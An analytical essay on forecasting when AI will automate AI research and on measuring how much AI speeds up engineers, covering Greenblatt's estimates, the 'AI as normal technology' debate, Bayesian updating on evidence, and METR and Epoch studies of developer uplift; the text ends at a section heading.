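Anthropic has said that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A reader of AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter objected that one could have said the same when C, C++ or Java came into use, because each let programmers produce far more machine code for every line they typed. Narayanan similarly says that there have been many waves of programming tools since machine code, each of which made programmers nearly ten times as productive, and that employment in software engineering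 grew by a factor of something like 10,000 over that time.

The best reply is that AI is general. A compiler translates programs, and however good it gets, it will never read the results of an experiment and suggest why the experiment failed. A language model that writes code can attempt that too, and a better model is often better at both. The digital computer was also a general tool, but people had to write a program for each new job, which they increasingly don't have to do for a language model. So the comparison with compilers doesn't show that AI help is no evidence of an earlier date. Clark and Narayanan still disagree about how far this generality extends.

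A more technical version of the objection applies to the common practice of forecasting by extending past trends. Researchers' tools were improving throughout the period such a trend covers. Suppose better tools made AI researchers 10% more productive every year. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes this will continue, so an AI assistant that adds another 10% only keeps the trend going. If she moves her date earlier because of the assistant, she counts it twice. Greenblatt warns against this in his own case. He had always assumed that AI progress would speed up as full automation got closer, so he can't treat the speedup as new evidence merely because it has begun.

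If the speedup from AI help keeps growing, progress accelerates beyond its earlier trend. Earlier tools didn't provide a speedup that grew in this way, for example from 10% one year to 30% the next and 80% the year after. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests this kind of acceleration, but AI help is only one possible cause. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose nearly twice as fast from 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. Anthropic says its staff were then using chatbots for tasks such as generating short snippets, which they copied into text editors, so something other than AI help with engineering probably caused most of that acceleration.

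We should also expect AI to automate the easy part of engineering first. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something that the engineer understands well enough to take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work, and thinks the other two parts are growing as AI shrinks this one. On this view, rapid automation of coding is weak evidence of how fast progress will be afterwards.

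Someone who believes the date is near can reply that the human share of the whole job is shrinking, as long as they measure it by what people contribute. The share of lines that AI writes is a poor measure, since engineers may work just as many hours on something else. Greenblatt uses a better measure from Ajeya Cotra. AI research reaches "parity" when a company would do better to dismiss everyone working on it than to go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt gives parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 and full automation perhaps 26%. By full automation he means that dismissing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. So he thinks that if parity arrives by then, AI will probably also have taken over nearly all the remaining work. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right.

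Headlines about AI-written code are weak evidence of an earlier date, because people who expect human-level AI soon and people who expect it late both expected useful coding assistants. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) lists what Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and others agreed on despite their very different timelines. They expected that automating part of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. They also agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029.

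One reply draws on the same essay, whose authors expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods, until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do. If AI now completes long, real tasks without supervision, it is doing so earlier than people with late timelines expected.

### Why engineering changes before progress doubles

In 2025 Greenblatt argued that engineering inside AI companies would noticeably change long before AI progress became more than twice as fast. He was responding to people, mostly employees of those companies, who expected AI to greatly speed up its own development within a year or two.

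He considered an AI that could complete about half of self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks. Real tasks are harder for AI than benchmark tasks, so he assumed that such an AI would have a time horizon of about 16 hours on METR's tests. He expected AI to reach that horizon in roughly 1.3 years. He doubted that it could make engineers more than four times as fast, and thought twice as fast was about right.

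He then worked out what this would do to AI progress as a whole. If engineers become $e$ times as fast, he assumed that all research labour together becomes $e^{0.7}$ times as fast, because engineering is only part of it. Experiments also need computing power, so better software arrives only $(e^{0.7})^{0.6} = e^{0.42}$ times as fast. Finally, part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster engineers don't enlarge. If software research accounts for a share $s$ of progress, then

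$$\text{speedup of AI progress as a whole} = 1 + s\,(e^{0.42} - 1).$$

Greenblatt estimated $s$ at about 0.55, and at no more than 0.65. At 0.65, making engineers twice as fast speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.2, and making them four times as fast speeds it up by a factor of 1.5. He considered these figures generous. His central estimate of the speedup from the eight-hour AI was 1.15x, and he gave a 15% chance that it would more than double the pace of progress. Almost half of that 15% came from ways AI could help that don't resemble human labour, such as producing large amounts of training material for its successors.

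He also checked the result against a simple growth model. Suppose that AI help makes progress 1.05 times as fast today and will make it 3.6 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists, which is five years away at today's unaided pace. Let $Y$ be the number of years of ordinary progress made so far, and let the speedup grow exponentially between the two points:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = 1 + 0.05 \times 52^{\,Y/5}.$$

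The superhuman coder then arrives after about 3.5 years instead of five, but progress doesn't reach twice its unaided pace until about year three. AI help can therefore shorten the wait by 30% even though the overall pace looks unremarkable for most of it. A forecaster who waits for a doubling before changing her date would, in this case, change it only about six months before the superhuman coder arrives.

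Greenblatt expected this in-between period to last roughly 1.5 to 4 years, and he predicted two mistakes people would make during it. Sceptics would claim that the intelligence explosion had happened and done no harm, and people at AI companies would repeatedly and wrongly predict full automation within months. He still thought serious concern about the next two years would be justified, because nobody could confidently rule out a large jump from the next training run.

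The first half of his prediction has held up well, because engineering at these companies has clearly changed. The second half looks more doubtful. His central estimate for about the end of 2026 was 1.1x, far below METR's 1.9x for Anthropic. METR's figure is less than a doubling, AI may not have caused all of it, and it covers only one company. Still, it is much closer to the outcome he gave a 15% chance than to the one he thought most likely.

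### Large software tasks that are easy to check

Early in 2026, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a bit below 30%. He had found AI far better than he expected at one kind of work: large software projects that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and inexpensive to check. Rebuilding an existing program is an example, because one can run both versions and compare what they do.

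The AI first writes a set of tests, then keeps working to pass them until the budget runs out. A mistake usually causes a test to fail, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years. That is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times as long.

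He tried this out with software he had written to coordinate many AI agents. On two projects that would take people somewhere between 3 and 30 years, the AI did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and the code was poor. He also gave the AI an AI research task, improving something that others had already optimised well. This time it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. These are one researcher's impressions of tasks he doesn't name, but he used the same setup for both, so the contrast is more informative than either result alone.

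Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of AI research is easy. That part includes writing an efficient version of an experiment from an exact specification and building straightforward internal tools. Most other research needs either expensive experiments to check an idea or good judgement about which idea to try. If a company's AI excelled only at the easy part, other work would soon limit the company's progress.

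He shortened his timeline anyway, mainly because the results showed that AI was more capable than he had thought. He also saw them as an early case of accelerating growth in the time horizon. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. A further reason was that AI would speed up research, though he was unsure by how much. Most of this update would still be justified if AI help saved AI companies very little time.

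He also listed as evidence against short timelines that AI's judgement in unclear cases was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. At the pace of improvement he saw then, he thought AI was at least several years from matching the best experts at getting results out of expensive experiments. Claude Opus 5's preliminary results on research taste suggest that this estimate may have been too cautious.

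### The case for treating AI as normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor claim that AI will change the world as electricity did, gradually and through many people's decisions. Narayanan still considers AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution.

They argue that several steps separate an AI's abilities from their effects. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws adapt, which takes decades. Narayanan gives the example of factories, whose owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, and to reorganise the building, the training and the work around the assembly line.

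News from AI companies should therefore hardly change a forecast of AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that readers shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough, because they expect slow effects even if abilities improve rapidly. Their position is consistent, but little that happens inside an AI company could prove it wrong. They name one exception in a footnote, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be mistaken and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They are also turning their evaluation project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for abilities that could have transformative effects.

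In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why the outside world might slow AI down. A self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions to produce the data needed to improve it. This takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Their argument is strong for milestones that depend on the whole economy, but much weaker for an Automated Coder. An AI company that uses its own coding agents avoids most of these obstacles because it can run many tests in minutes, its own staff are the users, and it can reorganise itself without asking anyone else to change.

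The argument about a milestone inside an AI company therefore has to be about what AI can do, and Narayanan's keynote is more relevant to that than the original essay. He said that "recursive self-improvement" could refer to very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests many small changes to its own design, a program tests them all, and the company keeps those that work. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search", after the long-established practice of automatically testing a model's settings. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into AI. He takes self-improvement in the lab seriously but thinks humanlike creativity is still very far off.

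He also reported that reliability had lagged behind ability. Over roughly two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy on two benchmarks rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and a company could then hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, so that somebody has to check everything. Readers can't tell from most reports of AI-written code which of these is true.

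Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and to come out of it so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. If they are right about the loop, this answers most of Narayanan and Kapoor's points. But the argument assumes a short timeline, so it can't also be a reason to believe in one. Support for the date has to come from the group's separate forecasts and from observations that would be surprising if Narayanan and Kapoor were right.

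### How far one observation should move a forecast

Consider Dina, who gives even odds to an Automated Coder before 2030. By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply her odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what she has observed if the milestone comes before 2030 divided by its probability if it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{early} \mid E)}{P(\text{late} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{early})}{P(E \mid \text{late})}.$$

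She first learns that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Suppose she would have given this a 95% chance if the Automated Coder is coming before 2030 and a 70% chance if it isn't. The ratio of the two is about 1.36, so her probability rises from 50% to $0.95/(0.95+0.70)$, or about 58%.

Suppose she had instead learned that AI regularly completes month-long research projects from a loose brief, without human intervention, and that other researchers rely on the results. She would have given this a 60% chance if the date is early and 20% if it is late. The ratio is 3, so her probability of an early date rises to 75%. Even if the date is early, this observation was less likely than the first one, but it raises her probability more because it would be much less likely if the date is late.

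These numbers are invented, but the asymmetry they illustrate is real. If AI had *not* come to write most of the code, Dina's probability of an early date would have dropped to $0.05/(0.05+0.30)$, or about 14%. Useful coding AI was close to a precondition for an early date, so its absence would have been strong evidence against one, even though its arrival is only weak evidence for one. People can therefore reasonably call AI-written code a necessary step towards human-level AI without shortening their timelines much when it arrives.

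Dina can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. If five companies announce that AI writes most of their code and she multiplies her odds by 1.36 each time, her probability of an early date reaches 82%. But the companies use similar models for similar work, so after the first announcement she should have expected the other four whether the date is early or late.

People who disagree about AI-written code often disagree about the 70% figure. Someone who thinks coding assistants would have arrived by now in any case will put it at 95%, so the news won't change when they expect human-level AI. The joint essay in Asterisk is a reason to choose a high figure, because people who expect human-level AI to arrive late did expect partial automation.

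Running the calculation backwards shows how strong someone found their evidence. Greenblatt's move from 15% to between 26% and 30% implies a likelihood ratio of 2 to 2.4. He therefore took everything he learned in early 2026, including those months of autonomous software work, as stronger evidence than Dina's first observation and weaker evidence than her second.

### Telling strong observations from weak ones

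An observation is strong evidence of an earlier date if people who expect a late date would have thought it unlikely. The table sorts some possible findings by this test.

| What to look at | Expected whether the date is near or far | Much likelier if the date is near |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | AI succeeds where tests give a quick, cheap answer | AI succeeds where only an expert can judge the result |
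| Supervision | People redirect the AI every few hours | AI finishes projects of several weeks and corrects its own mistakes |
| Reliability | AI fails unpredictably, so people review everything | People can tell in advance which tasks they can hand over |
| Speedup | It grows about as fast as it did with earlier tools | It grows faster each year, after allowing for extra computing power |
| Human share | People work as much as before, on other tasks | The company would lose more by giving up AI than by losing its researchers |

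Researchers can test some of these directly. In his keynote, Narayanan described a project that gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that a team has already written up but not yet made public. The agents can't find the answer online, and people who have thought about the problem for months judge the agents' work. Good results on such somewhat open-ended problems would be much stronger evidence than another record on a programming benchmark. Repeating a task many times would show whether the AI succeeds reliably. Recording how often people stepped in, as well as how long the AI ran, helps measure supervision. Greenblatt thought that 15 minutes of advice a day would have improved his projects considerably, because the AI often made mistakes that were obvious to a person who barely knew the work.

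The speedup is the hardest to test, because computing power was also growing. Ball expected 2026 to be an unusually fast year partly because AI companies were about to start using much larger data centres, and Greenblatt also expected a substantial increase in the computing power used for training. A company's models could have improved faster in 2026 even if its engineers had gained nothing from AI. To attribute the faster improvement to AI help, an analyst needs to know how much computing power the company used and how much faster its staff worked.

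## Measuring how much AI speeds up engineers

To measure how much AI speeds up an engineer, researchers need to know how long the same job would have taken her without it, but she only does the job once. Researchers have taken AI away for some tasks and compared the times. They have also asked engineers for their own estimates, and used AI models to estimate from the finished code how long people would have needed to write it by hand. The estimates range from 0.84x, meaning that AI made people slower, to about 13x for one heavy user.

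Better models explain only part of that range. The 13x figure comes from METR's data for January 2026. A month later, METR published a trial of fairly recent tools in which newly recruited developers saved about 4% of their time. The two studies involved different people and tasks, and used the same name for different measures.

### The trial in which AI made developers slower

METR's first randomised trial ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to write) picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting bigger jobs into pieces of an hour or two. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard,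 and any clear difference in average time should be due to the AI.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers believed they had been faster. METR later put their perceived speedup at about 32%, and reported that they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. The result also surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

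This trial's measurement of coding uplift is out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025. METR also never claimed that its setting represented most software engineering. The gap between perceived and measured speed remains more relevant, because it concerns how well people judge their own work and so affects every method that relies on asking them. But the evidence for the gap is thin, since METR knows of no other study that ran both a survey and an experiment on the same people about the same quantity. Nobody has measured whether the gap is still 40 points with today's tools.

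### The developers who stayed away

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones.

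A developer who spends 18% less time on each task is 22% faster, not 18%. Each task takes 0.82 of the old time, so the developer can finish $1/0.82 = 1.22$ times as many in a day. The gap between the two percentages widens as the time saved grows. Spending 50% less time means working at 2x the speed, and 90% less time means 10x. The table converts both trials to speeds.

| Group | Change in time per task | Speed with AI | Confidence interval for the speed |
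|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both later intervals include 1x, so these numbers alone don't rule out that AI made no difference. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

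The main problem is which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. A trial of all ten would show a saving of 34%, or a speedup of about 1.5x. If he leaves out those four, the trial would show a saving of 10%, or about 1.1x, even though every measurement in it is correct.

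METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier, although it thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. There were other problems within the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the work being compared was not quite the same. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, and then had trouble saying how many hours the first task had taken.

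METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also notes that the people and tasks missing from the trial seem to be a minority, which limits the error. But the missing people are likely to be the most active users of AI, whose working habits most resemble those at an AI company.

A reanalysis of METR's public data gives some idea of how much the selection could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), found a time saving of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the sample. That raised the overall saving to 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. These assumptions lean towards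 a high figure, but the true saving could be higher still, because the withheld tasks may be unlike any in the data. For example, developers were unlikely to submit a 20-hour job that AI could do in two hours.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Developers who hold tasks back are a nuisance in an experiment, but outside it they are behaving sensibly. AI makes some tasks much cheaper than others, so people do more of the cheap ones. A single "speedup" then has no clear meaning until someone says which tasks it refers to. METR distinguishes three measures:

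- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times faster a person could do, with AI, the work she did before she had it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how many times longer the work she does now would take her without AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how many times more valuable her output is now than before, given that she has rearranged her time.

In symbols, let task $j$ take $t_j^0$ hours before AI and $t_j^1$ hours with it, and let a person do $x_j^0$ of that task in a day before AI and $x_j^1$ afterwards. Then

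$$\text{old-task uplift} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0}, \qquad \text{new-task uplift} = \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}.$$

Suppose a researcher named Eva used to spend six hours of her eight-hour day on analysis and two hours building dashboards (screens that display data). AI lets her build dashboards ten times as fast but doesn't help with her analysis. She now spends four hours a day on each.

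With AI, her old day's work would take $6 + 0.2 = 6.2$ hours instead of 8, so her old-task uplift is $8/6.2$, or 1.29x. Her new day's work includes four hours of analysis, plus dashboards. Without AI, the dashboards would take 40 hours and the whole day's work 44, so her new-task uplift is $44/8$, or 5.5x. Both figures are correct for the same person using the same tool.

The value of Eva's work has risen by a factor between 1.29 and 5.5. With AI, she could have kept her old mix of work and done 1.29 times as much of it. She chose a different mix, so she must value it at least as much. Before AI, she could have produced today's mix, but eight hours would have been enough for only 1/5.5 of today's output. She preferred her old mix, so today's output can't be worth more than 5.5 times the old. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that these bounds hold for anyone who divides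 her time as well as possible, provided that doubling the amount of everything she does also doubles its value. The economist A. A. Konüs used the same reasoning in the 1920s to show how far a price index can stray from the true cost of living.

A range from 1.29x to 5.5x is too wide to be of much use, but Eva's change of habits narrows it. The economist Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, gives a formula in a draft, Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*:

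$$\text{uplift in value} = \left((1-s) + s\,\beta^{\,\varepsilon-1}\right)^{1/(\varepsilon-1)}.$$

Here $s$ is the share of time spent, before AI, on the task that AI speeds up, $\beta$ is the speedup factor, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a person replaces one kind of work with the other. For Eva, $s$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 10. The ratio of her time on dashboards to her time on analysis tripled from one third to one, and in this model that tripling equals $\beta^{\,\varepsilon-1}$. So $\varepsilon$ is about 1.48, and the uplift in value is $1.5^{2.1}$, or about 2.3x.

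The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. Cunningham calculates that when AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times as fast, her output rises by 9% if she can't replace other work with it at all, by 17.5% if she keeps the same split of hours, and by 40% if the elasticity is 2. He also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when the savings are large, as Eva's tenfold saving is. The 2.3x is therefore only a reasonable guess for a person who has cut her analysis by a third to make room for dashboards.

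### Cadillac tasks

The extreme case is a task that a person would never have done by hand but now does often because it has become easy. METR's staff call this a "Cadillac task", as in selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. The buyer benefits, but by less than the difference between the two list prices, because she would never have paid full price for the Cadillac.

Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once a Claude model could produce a working app in one attempt. Each app would previously have taken him months and now takes minutes. He had written almost no such software before, which is a sign that he didn't value it much relative to the effort. For tasks like these, new-task uplift can exceed the uplift in value by any factor. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this partly explains why workers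 report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

The gap between old-task and new-task uplift also grows as AI improves. METR gives the example of a programmer who spends half his time writing documents and half writing code. If AI doubles his coding speed, old-task uplift is 1.33x and new-task uplift is 1.5x, so it hardly matters which one a survey or trial measures. If AI makes him five times as fast at coding, they are 1.67x and 3x. The choice of measure made little difference with the tools of 2023, but it can now change the answer by nearly a factor of two.

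The ordering can also fail because people divide their time according to what they believe about AI. Someone who wrongly thinks that AI speeds up a certain kind of job will take on more of those jobs, and her new tasks may then be the ones where AI helps least. The first METR trial shows that people's beliefs can be wrong enough for this to happen. People also use AI for a while even when it slows them down, to learn how to use it.

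Broad categories can hide shifts between the tasks within them. Two Anthropic researchers, Tamkin and McCrory, estimated in 2025 that using Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took the 11% of work tasks (weighted by wages) for which people regularly use Claude, assumed a fivefold speedup on them, and calculated $0.11 \times \ln 5$. METR thinks the figure is probably too high, even though the list of tasks dates from before AI, which would normally make the estimate a lower bound. A translator, for example, may spend the same share of her week on translation as before but give Claude only the passages it handles well, so the fivefold speedup doesn't apply to the rest.

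### Asking technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked about speed and value separately. The median answer for speed was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

One version asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The last asked what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. That fraction should have been the reciprocal of the number of months, but it wasn't, which METR says surprised it. Part of the range from 1.4x to 2x therefore comes from the wording of the questions.

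The theory of old and new tasks predicts that people will report more speed than value, and they do, though METR had expected a bigger difference. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week on a website that would have taken her 30 times as long by hand. Her speedup is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$x, but the website is all she gains from it.

The respondents also put their uplift in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure matches what the developers in the first trial believed at the time, although METR's measurements showed that AI slowed them down. The respondents are different people, and some of them may really have gained in early 2025. But because the developers were mistaken, the match is no reason to trust the respondents' memory, and the 2x figure comes from the same kind of self-estimate.

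Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey. Many other respondents were METR's own staff or acquaintances, and METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. People who think a lot about AI are probably overrepresented. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They know about the 40-point gap, and METR tentatively thinks this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though it may have made them overcorrect.

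METR also read the seven responses in which at least two of the value answers were 10x or more. It could look at public work by two of these respondents, and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It believed that a third respondent's agents really were doing an impressive amount of productive work, but suspected that most of the gain was in quantity. Informal polls produce even higher numbers. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their speedup at up to 12x, which METR treats as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

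People judge their own speed poorly, so some surveys instead ask what they would give up to keep AI tools. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there would have traded 30% of their team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its headcount, to keep coding agents for three months. These answers show that people would hate to lose the tools, but they are hard to convert into a speedup because the trades were hypothetical and employees don't receive most of the value of their own work. Some of METR's respondents offered more than their entire pay.

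### Estimating the missing hours from transcripts and code

Coding agents leave a complete record of what they did, so researchers can study ordinary work without taking away anyone's tools. Amy Deng of METR studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. She estimated the time each person spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message, counting each window only once even if several agents were running. An AI model then read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to get the same result, with instructions to count failed and abandoned work as zero.

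Dividing the second figure by the first gave averages from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person. Deng considers these figures soft upper bounds, and METR published the study as exploratory. She had only 34 human estimates to check the AI judge against. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three of them, and usually too high. Several of her colleagues, who had read the research on overestimation, also estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their figures were lower than the judge's. The ten-minute windows may also inflate the result, because half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing isn't counted.

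Even perfect estimates from transcripts would overstate how much AI increases a person's whole output, because transcripts cover only the work for which people chose to use AI. Many of the tasks are also new, in that the person would not have done them without AI. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, three and a half were new, and they accounted for about 47% of the hours the sample was estimated to take by hand. Transcript estimates are therefore closest to a measure of new-task uplift, on the work where AI helps most.

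In the study, the person with the 13x saving kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials could not have found this difference because developers were supposed to do one task at a time. Seven people are too few to show that running agents in parallel caused the saving, and the extra tasks may have been worth less. But a trial that forbids parallel work will probably miss more of AI's effect each year.

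Epoch AI applied a similar method to engineers at OpenAI, which develops its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository that records who added what and when. For the 41 people with permission to change the code directly, Epoch had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the hours for each person and day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

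That 2% is unreliable because the repository was new and the quarter contained only 101 such days, so the figure represents just two days. The next two quarters, in the second half of 2025, give a better baseline of 0.7% and 1.0%. The share then rose to 5.1% and 8.2% in the first two quarters of 2026. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work followed the same pattern, rising from about 7% to 25%. Both shares jumped around the turn of the year, when METR's second trial was ending.

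It is harder to say how large the change was. The three models agreed closely on which contributions were bigger, but on a typical one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no human estimates to check them against. Epoch calls its figures an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI these engineers would have built less, or built it differently. Its data also don't include the hours contributors actually worked, so they can't be used to calculate a speedup ratio. On 75% of days in the latest quarter, the estimate was under 12 hours, which a determined person could work without AI.

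### Comparing a new model with an older one

If engineers won't work without AI, researchers can compare how well they do with two different models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster.

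The participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. METR chose the task, so participants could not hold back a favourite one, and nobody had to give up AI to take part. This removes the two biggest faults of the late-2025 trial. Counting only active human time also deals with the hours in which an agent works alone, but it means that the 1.8x measures labour saved and gives little indication of how soon the job was done.

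The 1.8x is the gain from one model to the next, so the gain over working without AI must be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. Multiplying it by the 1.22x for the returning developers in the second trial would not give a reliable estimate of 2.2x for coding uplift in late 2026, because the two numbers come from different people doing different work, and the earlier trial did not measure the effect of Opus 4.6. The task also suits AI unusually well, because a program's running time is easy to measure. The difference might be much smaller on a task in which the engineer first had to find out what was wrong with an experiment. METR describes its notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts, and this one reports a pilot meant to test the method.

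### Which method for which question

Randomised trials are the best evidence on whether AI saves time on a given kind of task, as long as the researchers choose the tasks. Without random assignment, nobody can tell whether a task went quickly because of the AI or because it was easy. The late-2025 trial had random assignment, but the researchers lost control over the choice of tasks, so its speedup estimates of 1.04x and 1.22x are useful mainly as lower bounds for the people it covered.

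The transcripts and the Codex data give an upper bound on the speedup. If an engineer says that AI makes him 20 times as productive but his transcripts imply 5 times, he is wrong unless the difference comes from work that the transcripts don't cover. The data are a poor basis for a central estimate because nearly all of their known errors inflate the speedup.

The best way to see whether uplift is growing is to repeat one method without changing it. An AI judge that always doubles the true number of hours still gets the trend right, so Epoch's rise from about 1% to 8% is more informative than either figure alone. Cadillac tasks make the trend slightly less reliable, because people take on more of them as AI gets cheaper, and the overstatement then grows along with uplift.

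None of these methods directly measures value, which is what matters for research. The survey's estimate of 1.4x to 2x comes closest, and given what the first trial showed about self-assessment, the lower part of that range is easier to believe for early 2026. A true figure of 1.5x would be consistent with a floor of about 1.2x, a perceived speedup of 3x, and transcript savings that are mostly higher still. But that figure would describe technical workers in general. Engineers inside AI companies have stronger models and run more of them at once, and forecasters have no independent trial of those engineers to draw on.

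### What a better study would look like

METR has listed several ways to improve its study design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay would keep reluctant developers in the study. Assigning AI to each developer for all of her work, instead of task by task, would stop developers from holding tasks back, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the results would be less precise. For surveys, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge a colleague's output more realistically than the colleague does. It also suggests asking respondents how much they would lose if they went without AI for a month, then taking AI away from some of them for that long.

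Cunningham proposes attaching a nuisance to using AI, such as five minutes of puzzles before each task, and recording which tasks people then drop. If people drop a task because of a five-minute delay, it can't have been worth much, however many hours it would have taken by hand. By varying the delay, a researcher could estimate how much people value each kind of AI-assisted work, which had to be guessed from a formula in Eva's case.

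An AI company could combine these ideas at moderate cost. Each engineer would write two plans for the coming week, one for working with the newest model and one for working with a year-old model. A coin toss would decide which model she gets, and she would follow the matching plan, using as many agents at once as she likes. Managers who don't know which model she had would rate what she delivered, and the difference in ratings between the two models would estimate the uplift in value. Other engineers would then redo a sample of tasks from both plans with both models, which would give the old-task and new-task figures. Few engineers would refuse to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI.

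Such a study would measure the gain over last year's model, so the company would have to repeat it every year and multiply the results to get a long-run figure. It would also need several hundred engineer-weeks, because the value of one person's output varies widely from week to week for reasons unrelated to AI. The ratings would be the weakest part, because a manager can tell within days whether a tool works but may need months to find out whether an experiment was worth running.

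## Reading the figures AI companies publish about AI in their own work

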